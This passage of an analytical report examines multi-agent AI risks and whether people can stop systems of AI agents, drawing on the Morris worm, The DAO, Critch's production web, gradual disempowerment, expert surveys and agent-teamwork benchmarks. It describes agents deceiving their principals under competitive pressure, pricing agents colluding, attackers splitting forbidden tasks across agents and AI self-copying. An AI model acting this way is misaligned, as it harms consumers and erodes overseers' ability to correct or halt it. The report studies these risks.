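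Critics doubt that anyone could prove the theory wrong. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that a long record without accidents does not refute it, because a normal accident could still happen. They add that whether an accident counts as normal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The book prices illustrate this second problem. Nothing broke if the system consists of only the two pricing programs, but if it also includes the employees who should have checked the prices now and then, the accident was an ordinary component failure. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory, since designers keep acting as if it were false.

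Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He objects that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, defines its concepts poorly, has little to offer policymakers and appears to be wrong in parts.

Part of the theory can still be defended as a comparative claim. If complexity and tight coupling matter, otherwise similar systems with more of both should have more accidents that begin with several small failures. Perrow himself gives a reason why evidence from such comparisons is scarce. After an accident, investigators blame whatever conditions they find, but they do not examine plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

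### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The five mechanisms describe how harm comes about. Hammond and colleagues instead sort the failures of AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance through, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without this training, even though each correctly followed the rules it had learned. The result complicates the advice to make agents more diverse. Diversity protects a bank from simultaneous withdrawals, but it can cause failures when agents need to follow the same rule.

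Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any case in which agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Both the pizzerias' advertising and a war are conflicts in this sense.

Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that adjusted prices automatically. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, this raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station. If the owners were pleased with this, the programs served them well at drivers' expense, and making the programs more loyal to the owners would not have lowered the price of petrol.

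Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at understanding one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which could get worse because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its principal's interests against everyone else's. A remedy for conflict can also make collusion easier. For example, agents that could make binding agreements would avoid many conflicts but would find it easier to fix prices.

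They add seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer cannot trust a seller's description of a used car, so a sale that would benefit both falls through. |
| Network effects | Errors accumulate as agents pass information along, or many agents depend on one model and fail together. |
| Selection pressures | Developers and users keep the agents that beat their rivals, which may favour aggressive or deceptive ones. |
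| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that keep adapting to one another get into loops, cycles or chaos. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss a deal because neither can bind itself, or carry out a threat by mistake because they have bound themselves too firmly. |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires an ability or a goal that none of its members has. |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker divides a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps and gives each step to a different agent. |

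A small experiment shows how errors accumulate. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to below 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost roughly 6 per cent of the remaining facts, which an editor might tolerate if it happened only once.

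The classification also includes cases outside the view that loyal devices can fail together. An attacker who splits up a forbidden task is misusing the agents, and an agent that has become deceptive under competitive pressure may also deceive its own principal. The driving experiment, the article-rewriting test and GovSim were simulations or small tests, and they used models that are now several generations old. Of the evidence described here, only the petrol prices show agents in ordinary commercial use doing measurable harm.

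### A warning about obedient agents

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* appeared on Schneier's website in November 2025. It discusses one of his books and is evidently by somebody else. Schneier's own 2016 essay focused on who would control the world-sized robot. The later article is about the risk that "millions or billions of agents" will each do exactly what they should and together cause a disaster.

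It opens with an invented catastrophe in July 2028. A minor bug disables a large internet provider, and the agents of many online companies start up replacement servers at other cloud firms. The agents at those firms mistake the surge in requests for a cyberattack and shut out new customers. Companies with their own servers switch to them, which drives up electricity demand, and the power utilities' agents respond with rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars pull over, trapping ambulances in the traffic jam. Small investors' trading agents chase the unusual price movements until the authorities temporarily close all markets.

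Most of these agents make a defensible choice given what they can see. A cloud firm's agent that receives a sudden flood of requests cannot easily tell desperate customers from attackers, and a perfectly loyal replacement with the same information might also block them. But the story needs a long run of bad luck. Five steps lead from the bug to the trapped ambulances, and if each follows from the one before only half the time, the whole sequence happens once in 32 times. A single engineer who recognises the requests as genuine could interrupt it.

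The article concedes that experts could dispute the details, but argues that the variety of agents matters more than any one scenario. This reply is reasonable because a disaster can happen by many routes. If there were 100 independent routes, each with a 1 in 32 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 96 per cent. But the reply works only if the routes are numerous and largely independent, and Schneier on Security does not estimate either. One well-placed safeguard, such as reserve electricity, might block dozens of routes at once.

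### What the view has to show

Supporters of this view need evidence that failures among loyal agents do substantial harm outside simulations, and that the harm would continue even with better agents. Without it, the view is only a list of possibilities. The book prices are not such evidence, because a sensible upper limit in either program would have stopped the rise. The petrol prices are stronger evidence, but they show only that drivers paid too much, not that nobody could stop the system.

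Anyone who holds this view must also be able to identify in advance which systems are in danger. For pairs of pricing programs, the prediction is exact, since prices will spiral upwards only when the product of the two factors is above 1. An investigator could test this on a thousand such pairs from a marketplace, including all those whose prices stayed normal. Perrow found that accident investigations lacked this comparison. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have much work to do to identify the specific causal chains for advanced AI agents.

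Finally, the argument requires that people cannot stop the chain of events in time. Harm that comes from agents' interactions can be addressed by changing how they interact. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, staggered software updates, limits on the number of agents in a system, and charges like those for driving into a crowded city. A company can apply all of these to its own agents, but Reid and colleagues stress that when agents belong to many organisations, failures can arise that are beyond any single organisation's controls. The bank with 10,000 savers, for example, cannot tell their assistants to take turns, and no saver has a reason to go last.

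## The view that people lose the power to stop the system

Some people care less about why a system of agents goes wrong than about whether anyone can still halt it or live without it. They could tolerate both a camera that acts against its owner and a trading program that follows its owner's instructions but feeds a crash, as long as somebody can switch them off and carry on. They also worry about systems in which every agent is corrigible, because an agent that would obey an order to stop will keep running if nobody can deliver the order, or if everyone is too afraid of the consequences to give it.

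### Four conditions for stopping

People can stop a system only if they meet four conditions:

- They notice that something is wrong.
- They can reach every part that has to stop.
- They can halt it before the harm becomes intolerable.
- They can afford to be without it for as long as the halt lasts.

Suppose 2,000 pharmacies leave their ordering to AI agents. After a news report about a possible insulin shortage, most of the agents raise their pharmacy's stock from one week's supply to two, which empties the warehouses. Most pharmacists see only a full fridge, so only someone who can see the total orders would notice the problem. The agents belong to 600 owners, some of whom can't be reached on a Sunday, and the first patients will run out of insulin on Tuesday. If the pharmacies no longer employ anyone who can order by hand, stopping the agents will also stop deliveries of every other medicine.

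People can't stop a system if they fail to meet even one of the conditions. If they met each condition nine times in ten, independently of the others, they could stop the system only about two times in three. In practice the conditions affect one another. An automatic halt, like those stock exchanges use to suspend trading, saves time but sometimes stops a healthy system, so it makes sense only where halts do little harm. A system can also restart if people miss a few parts of it, as when a message board that AI agents were using came back after people had cleared it.

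### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against his conviction, he wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was. The worm was supposed to spread widely without attracting attention, so it had to use little computing time and avoid accumulating copies on any one machine.

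Morris therefore made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy, and install itself only if the computer did not. But a programmer could have protected a computer by making it falsely report that it had a copy. To get around this, Morris had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

Morris underestimated how often the worm would check each computer for an existing copy. Suppose each copy found another already running seven times an hour. Under the one-in-seven rule, it would make one surplus copy an hour, and each surplus copy would do the same. Morris expected restarts to clear the copies, because shutting down a computer removed the worm and most computers were shut down every week or two. But in ten days each copy would have made about 240 others. The copies would have stopped accumulating only if each made fewer than one other on average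 before a shutdown removed it, which would have required a rule of about one in 1,700.

The real numbers were also high. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) includes a timeline compiled from messages between system administrators. A computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell's machines alone in seven and a half hours. Under the one-in-seven rule, that many attempts could have left about 32 surplus copies on a vulnerable machine. Princeton's main computer crashed, and a University of Utah computer that normally had fewer than ten programs waiting to run had about 100 within an hour or so of infection.

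Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to fight the worm, analysed its code and describes the rule slightly differently. He says one copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for other copies. He considers this the likely main cause of the overload, but the code had other faults. A copy that was due to shut down because another was running first spent some time guessing passwords, and on a busy machine the check could fail altogether.

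An FBI retrospective, *The Morris Worm*, estimates that the worm hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours. Spafford gives a lower figure, less than 5 per cent of machines.

People noticed the worm quickly, but reaching every copy was much harder. Administrators at Stanford found it about four hours after its release, although Spafford took it for a recurring hardware fault the next morning and asked for a restart. The worm had no mechanism for halting its spread, so Morris could not stop it when he saw what was happening. He contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 in the morning with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The network and its machines were so overloaded that the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. Administrators who had disconnected their computers to protect them had also cut themselves off from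 the remedies.

A group at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within 12 hours of the worm's discovery. They closed only one of the worm's routes, and computers at Purdue became infected again. A simple and effective defence followed that evening. By 8 November, six days after the release, most machines were back on the internet, though stray copies were still trying to spread in early December.

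The worm's author lost control of it within hours, but other people could still stop it, mainly because they could manage without the computers and networks they had to shut down. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 computers, and the Defense Communications Agency cut the mail links between the military and research networks for nearly a day. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. A university in 1988 could teach and do most of its research without a network for a week.

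The case is limited as evidence about loyal agents, because the worm broke into computers without their owners' permission. It therefore also supports the view that the danger comes from disloyal devices. Spafford, writing before the trial, thought Morris's motive was unknown and doubted that he had meant to limit the spread. But if the court's account is right, Morris lost control because he chose one number badly, and the worm's traffic then blocked the message that could have stopped it.

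### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund without managers. It ran on Ethereum, a ledger shared by thousands of computers. The fund consisted of programs stored on this ledger, and such programs run exactly as written. In spring 2016 investors put in about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on how to spend it. Nobody had the power to freeze the fund, which was part of its appeal, since investors did not have to trust a manager.

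In June 2016 an attacker found a flaw in the order in which the program handled withdrawals. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the program to a cash machine that checks the balance, pays out, and only then deducts the money. Someone with 100 dollars in the account could make thirty requests before the deduction and receive 3,000 dollars, because the balance would still show 100 dollars each time. The attacker took roughly 60 million dollars' worth of ether this way.

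The theft was easy to notice because everyone could see the withdrawals on the public ledger. But the program had no off switch, and its developers could not correct it once it was running. Volunteers protected much of the remaining money only by exploiting the same flaw to withdraw it first.

The program's rules made the attacker wait about four weeks before he could spend the money. Ethereum's developers used the delay to write new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. On 20 July most of the people who ran the ledger's computers switched to the new software. Others refused because they thought nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger. They kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

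So nobody could stop the fund from within, but people could still override it by changing the ledger it ran on. This fits Chin and colleagues' point that control is relative to who has it and at what level. It also suggests asking what any supposedly unstoppable system runs on and who controls that. AI agents, for example, run on computers in data centres whose owners can disconnect them.

However, the rescue depended on favourable circumstances. According to Fortune, all ether was then worth only about 1.5 billion dollars, so the attacker held enough to threaten everyone else's holdings. This gave people who normally disagreed a common reason to act, and the waiting period gave them time to do so. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. A proposal to release the money by changing the software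 again did not win enough support, and the ether stayed frozen.

### Companies that run without people

The worm and The DAO failed within hours, and everyone could see that something was wrong. In the gradual version of this view, there may be no obvious moment of failure. People hand over one task after another for good reasons, and by the time they want to stop the system, they depend on it too much to do so.

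Andrew Critch (2021) tells the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Software companies start selling AI management assistants. The assistants work so well that they replace managers and eventually chief executives, and companies that are slow to adopt them fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as mining, construction and manufacturing, increasingly trade with one another because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. They become what Critch calls a "production web", a group of companies that can meet all their needs by trading among themselves.

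At first the web makes people richer. It sells them goods at very low prices, and the workers it replaces receive generous payments. Regulators have trouble understanding what the companies are doing, and courts struggle to identify any harm because customers are better off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content. By the time people realise that the web's aims conflict with human survival, its facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies go on using up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

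The last part of the story requires machines that can maintain and defend themselves. The AI systems of 2026 can do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers, but they still depend on people for hardware, electricity and repairs. The earlier part requires only that companies keep choosing the cheaper and faster option.

Critch's main point is that the outcome doesn't depend on any particular company. He tells the story twice, with management automated first and then with engineering automated first, and it ends the same way. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues even if different agents take over the roles in it. Replacing one company with a more responsible one changes little, because if its owners get worried and put people back in charge, its prices rise and a competitor takes its customers.

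Two years later Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) included such harms in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. *TASRA* sorts harms by who is responsible. A company may release a system whose effects turn out larger or worse than it expected, or may knowingly accept the damage. Criminals or states may use AI as a weapon. Harm can also come from systems that many different people built and used, with no one uniquely accountable. Their example is the production web. In such a case it isn't clear whom a court should order to stop. A jury could convict Morris as an individual, but the production web might consist of 10,000 companies, each of which could truthfully say that stopping alone would have made no difference.

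### From competition to dependence

A hypothetical chain of bakeries illustrates the argument that competition leads to dependence and then to a loss of influence. The chain starts using an AI agent to buy its flour because a rival that uses one is selling bread more cheaply. At first a manager approves every purchase. But the agent finds bargains that last only a few minutes, so waiting for approval costs the chain money, and it stops requiring approval.

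In the first year, the chain's two human buyers could take over from the agent in an afternoon, at a cost of perhaps 1,000 euros. By the sixth year both have left, the mills deal only with other agents, and going back to human buyers would close the shops for two weeks and cost 2 million euros. Suppose the agent then starts overpaying by 100,000 euros a year. In the first year the owners would have switched it off at once, but now it would take 20 years of savings to recover the cost of doing so. The owners therefore no longer have a good reason to stop the agent, even though it would still obey an order to stop.

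So far the owners have lost only the option of stopping the agent, and they may still be able to correct it or buy a better one. A further argument is needed to show that dependence leads to lost influence, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes one for whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have few formal rights, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over the work, institutions can function without people's cooperation, so people can no longer influence them by withholding it.

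Kulveit and colleagues expect people's direct means of influence, such as votes, to weaken as well, because a loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others. Companies that earn most of their income from automated work can spend it on lobbying for laws that suit them. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. Political scientists have long argued, similarly, that the rulers of some oil states can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

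Kulveit and colleagues think that ordinary incentives could cause an existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. They think preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and a lot of new research.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario as a chain of events. Capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from their jobs, until they can't pay for their basic needs. Because no single agent or event is to blame, much of the protection would probably have to come late in the chain, according to the paper, through managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs. A basic income could keep people who lose their jobs from going hungry. But it would not restore the influence they had when they were needed, and they would depend even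 more on whoever paid it.

The weakest step in the argument may be the claim that people lose influence when their work is no longer needed. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote and own property. A supporter of the gradual view can reply that these governments still need the cooperation of millions of workers, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves. No country has ever been able to do without almost everyone's work, so neither side has a direct precedent.

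*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But the process might slow itself down. People who have lost their wages buy less, which gives companies less reason to expand. They can also vote for restrictions while their votes still count. For the gradual scenario to happen, dependence on AI has to grow faster than the resistance it provokes.

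### What the experts in the Delphi study said

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. One of the risks was "multi-agent risks", which included conflict, collusion and cascading failures. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in this risk.

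The experts did not rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe. But they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took sensible and affordable precautions. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent in this scenario. Multi-agent risks were not among them, so their figure lies between 5 and 10 per cent.

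Some written comments come very close to the view that people lose the power to stop the system. One expert expected people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents and to depend on them too heavily to "just turn it off". This expert compared releasing such agents to releasing an invasive species and hoping it turns out to be useful. Another worried less about one AI system suddenly becoming very powerful than about many cooperating systems that work too fast for people to oversee.

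A third expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. This expert was more hopeful and thought that transparency and proper controls on AI systems could reduce the dangers. If interaction between agents mainly amplifies other dangers, measures against cyberattacks or disloyal agents will also make groups of agents safer, but dependence on the whole system needs its own measures.

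These figures are opinions, and they may be too high. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The survey comments they published are a selection, which shows how some experts reason but not how many agree.

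The survey may also understate gradual dangers. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts found it easier to imagine an attack causing a catastrophe than slow social change doing so, and five years is a short time for a society to become dependent. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only twentieth when specialists rated severity.

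### Can people still coordinate?

Critics of the gradual view reply that companies and governments can resist competitive pressure. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although each manufacturer had a reason to keep selling them. After the Morris worm, the US defence research agency DARPA helped set up an emergency response team for computer security. The people who ran Ethereum agreed on a remedy in about five weeks. If a group of AI-run companies became dangerous, governments could pass a law binding all of them, and no company would lose customers by obeying it.

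These successes had features that a gradual loss of control might lack. The damage was visible and had an identifiable cause. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop substitutes. By contrast, the production web makes people richer for years before it harms them, and a country that restricts it may fall behind its rivals. Saeri and colleagues describe the same incentive among AI developers, since one that slows down bears the loss itself while everyone shares the benefit. Coordination is therefore most likely to succeed early, when restrictions require little sacrifice, but that is also when there is least evidence that they are needed.

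### Ownership and law

The shareholders of a fully automated company can still sell it, replace its software or close it, and governments can tax it or take away its licence. They can do this without understanding every decision the company makes. Few shareholders of a chip manufacturer could explain how to make a chip, but they can still dismiss its chief executive when profits fall. Critch has to explain why, in his story, all these people fail to use their powers for so long.

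A legal right is of little help to someone who can't judge when to use it. A board that dismisses one AI manager has to hire another, and if every candidate comes from the same few developers, the change may achieve little. Legal rights also depend on the people who enforce them. If courts, tax offices and police forces use AI agents to do most of their work, the system that enforces an order against an automated company may have the same faults as the company.

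But these points show only that ownership might fail, and they apply more in some cases than in others. A government that keeps human judges and inspectors, and can cut off a data centre's electricity, still has strong control over companies inside its borders, though much less over companies that spread their work across 50 countries.

### Is dependence a loss of control?

A city of a million people can't manage without piped water for a week, but people don't generally call its water system out of control. Engineers repair it one section at a time while the rest keeps running, and the council can replace the company that runs it if the company performs badly. People have depended in this way on sewers, electricity and modern farming for generations, and they are mostly better off for it. Under this report's definition, dependence becomes a loss of control only when people can no longer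 prevent outcomes they reject, and they can prevent many such outcomes by steering a system without stopping it.

This is a strong objection to treating every dependence as a danger. It also shows that people who become dependent on a system lose a safeguard against steering it badly, because they can no longer stop it without doing too much harm and have to rely on steering alone. Water engineers have good reason to trust their control of a water system, since pipes behave much the same from year to year and do not adapt to one another. Agents that learn, trade and write software may behave differently next year, so past success at steering them is weaker evidence that steering will keep working.

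Companies can measure how dependent they have become on their AI agents. Hospitals regularly test their backup generators by switching over to them, and a payment company could run without its agents for a day each quarter. If that day costs 10,000 euros one year and 500,000 the next, the company is losing the ability to stop the agents, even if nothing has gone wrong. It could separately test whether it can still steer them, by ordering them to change a routine and checking whether the whole system does so. A company that fails only the first test can steer its agents but can't do without them, like the city with its water supply. A company that fails both has no dependable way left to correct its agents.

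## The view that control mostly holds

Sceptics agree that agents misbehave and that groups of agents produce results nobody wanted, but they doubt that this amounts to a loss of control. They think decentralised systems fail often, but that most failures stay small because the whole system doesn't depend on any single part. If each agent follows a suitable rule, a disturbance can die down before anyone steps in. When a rule turns out to be wrong, people change it, usually after an early failure that did limited harm. The fly book's price fell as soon as one seller corrected it, and the internet has kept working through ten years of Mirai.

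### How senders cured a jam

The sceptics' best example is internet traffic. Computers send data in small packets. Machines called gateways pass the packets on, hold them in a queue when a link is busy, and discard them when the queue is full. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets it receives. If no acknowledgement arrives within a certain time, the sender treats the packet as lost and resends it.

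In October 1986 the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second to send now took almost seven minutes. It was the first of a series of "congestion collapses", which *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced largely to the way computers retransmitted data. When a queue grew long, acknowledgements came back late, and senders with badly set timers retransmitted packets that were still in the queue. The copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more acknowledgements and led to more copies. In one recorded transfer, a computer sent some of its data five times.

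Jacobson and Karels model the network's load in each short interval as Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁, where N is the new traffic and γ measures how much of the previous interval's load carries over, including the extra copies it causes. If N is 100 packets and γ is 0.5, the load settles at 200. If γ then rises to 1.2, the load reaches about 3,800 in ten intervals and keeps growing. As with the two book-pricing programs, the outcome depends on whether a factor is above or below 1.

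Their remedy changed how each sender adjusts its window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. The sender halves its window when a packet goes missing. As long as acknowledgements keep arriving, it enlarges the window by about one packet per round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return.

Queues in a congested network grow exponentially, so senders have to cut back exponentially to relieve the congestion. They do this by halving the number of packets they have in transit after each loss, so three losses in a row take a sender from 32 packets to four. They have to increase the number slowly because a network fills up quickly but takes a long time to clear, and senders that doubled it would overshoot repeatedly. They still need to keep testing for spare capacity because they get no signal when another sender finishes and frees part of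 the link.

The rule can even move senders towards equal shares. Suppose two senders use a path that holds 40 packets, one with a window of 30 and the other with 10. The path overflows, both lose a packet, and their windows halve to 15 and 5. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the path is full again, at 25 and 15. After the next loss and recovery, the windows are 22.5 and 17.5. The gap has shrunk from 20 packets to 5, although neither sender has any information about the other.

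Jacobson and Karels tested the rule with four pairs of computers sharing one link. Without it, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, about a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste, and one sender got a sixteenth as much capacity as the sender that got the most. With the rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the senders used the whole link, though two of them still got nearly twice as much capacity as the other two.

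The rule took three lines of code and required no change to the gateways, because missing packets already signalled congestion on every network. Jacobson and Karels added it to Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, along with better timers and a slower start for new connections. According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, Jacobson is widely credited with enabling the internet to grow. The collapse is evidence that devices can fail together even when each works for its user, since each computer was trying to deliver its user's data. But the fix shows that a better local rule can end such a failure without a central controller.

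### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Volunteers run programs called bots on Wikipedia to correct spelling, undo vandalism and maintain links. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied how often these bots reverted one another, or undid each other's edits by restoring an earlier version of the article. Their data covered 1,549 bots and 13 language editions, from 2001 to about 2010. Over the ten years, a bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even well-meant bots can end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

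Yasseri (2017), one of the researchers, warned in *Never mind killer robots* that big systems of self-driving cars or autonomous weapons could behave even less predictably. According to the original study, the gap between German and Portuguese bots disappears after adjusting for the Portuguese bots' greater number of edits, though Yasseri presented it as a sign that the German bots worked together better. The study also found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. Most of the disputes concerned links between language editions. Wikipedia began managing these links through a central database, Wikidata, in 2013, so Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict had since ended.

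A second team, Geiger and Halfaker (2017), doubted that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflict. Their paper, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, describes how a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Addbot was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant, though by count alone this would be the worst bot fight on record. Its operator had submitted the plan to Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, whose members discussed it and approved it within two days.

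Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven languages, from 2001 to 2016, and combined statistics with close study of individual cases. They found that the supposed fights were overwhelmingly routine and often collaborative work, although some were real conflicts. Reverts of other bots made up 0.5 to 1 per cent of bots' edits to articles. In English articles, 228,198 of the 244,793 reverts were the only one between that pair of bots on that article, whereas in a fight one would expect the other bot to revert back.

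Tsvetkova and colleagues took the slow pace of the reverts as a sign that bots' conflicts last for years. Geiger and Halfaker, who found a median delay of 62 days, took it as a sign of maintenance, since a bot that undoes a very old edit is probably applying a newer policy. The delay alone doesn't show which reading is right, because two bots that each visit an article once a month would also fight slowly. The number of reverts per pair is better evidence, but it is weakened because the re-analysis includes the clean-up of 2013, which came after the original study had ended. Reverts in English articles reached 99,694 that year, up from 13,512 in 2010.

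Anyone monitoring a group of agents could mistake a count of interactions for a count of conflicts. If one coding agent deletes another's work 500 times in a week, it may be sabotaging the project or tidying up as its owner asked, and the log of deletions would look the same. A count of conflicts would also have missed the harm done by the pricing programs at German petrol stations, which raised drivers' costs without undoing one another's work.

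### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for the sceptics in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in charge. A new AI method does not change much until somebody builds useful products with it and organisations rearrange their work around them. They expect this to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because a system has to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones.

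Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without approving its every step, by auditing and monitoring it, restricting what it can access, and building in automatic cut-offs like the trading halts on stock exchanges. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision. They also favour policies that help society absorb failures and recover from them, rather than drastic restrictions on AI.

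Gradual testing works best for a product that somebody introduces as a whole. A car charger can pass every test in the laboratory and in a trial home, but 200 chargers can together overload a street, and nobody decides to introduce them as a system. Reid and colleagues found that companies are cautious about connecting agents, but such systems still form because agents also affect one another through shared files. Competition can also make companies less cautious, as when the bakery chain stopped requiring a manager's approval because waiting cost it money.

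### Are agents too bad at teamwork to be dangerous?

Some evidence suggests that AI agents coordinate too poorly to pose a threat as a group. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University and the software company SAP, tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different but compatible features to the same program, which usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

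The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. They could agree on who would change which lines but still fail to agree on what the new code should do. The researchers examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42 per cent to agents ignoring what their partner had clearly told them, 32 per cent to broken promises, and 26 per cent to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a clash, and the partner acknowledged the warning but went ahead anyway. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

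Newer results have partly overtaken this finding. In May 2026 CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-5.5. Two agents working as equals now did almost as well as a single agent, and a pair did better than a single agent when one led and both shared a task list and notes. The set-up had also changed since January, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement.

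Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, then found faults in 183 of the 652 tasks, for example hidden tests that demanded something the instructions had not mentioned. They also built a system in which agents propose rules after repeated failures and, once a rule is approved, the software enforces it. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Test | One agent | Two equal partners | Two agents with more structure |
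|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| CooperBench: GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% (one leads) |
| The same GPT-5.5 runs without the faulty tasks | 66% | 59% | 74% (one leads) |
| Du and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60% (enforced rules) |

Du and colleagues had a stake in which tasks were excluded. Their system did about as well as a pair with a leader across all the tasks with a result, and did better only after they removed the faulty tasks. But removing those tasks did not change the order of the three GPT-5.5 arrangements. With Claude Opus 4.6, two equal partners still did only half as well as one agent. Enforced rules raised the pair's score above the single agent's, but only by two tasks out of 47, too few to show that the pair was better.

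Strong models may also cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a planning test for agents that act through a body, as robots do, average success fell only from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while weaker models declined more sharply.

Poor teamwork is therefore a weak and probably temporary safeguard. It also doesn't protect against failures that require no teamwork, such as the bank run or the blackout caused by chargers working as intended. Better coordination might prevent some of these failures.

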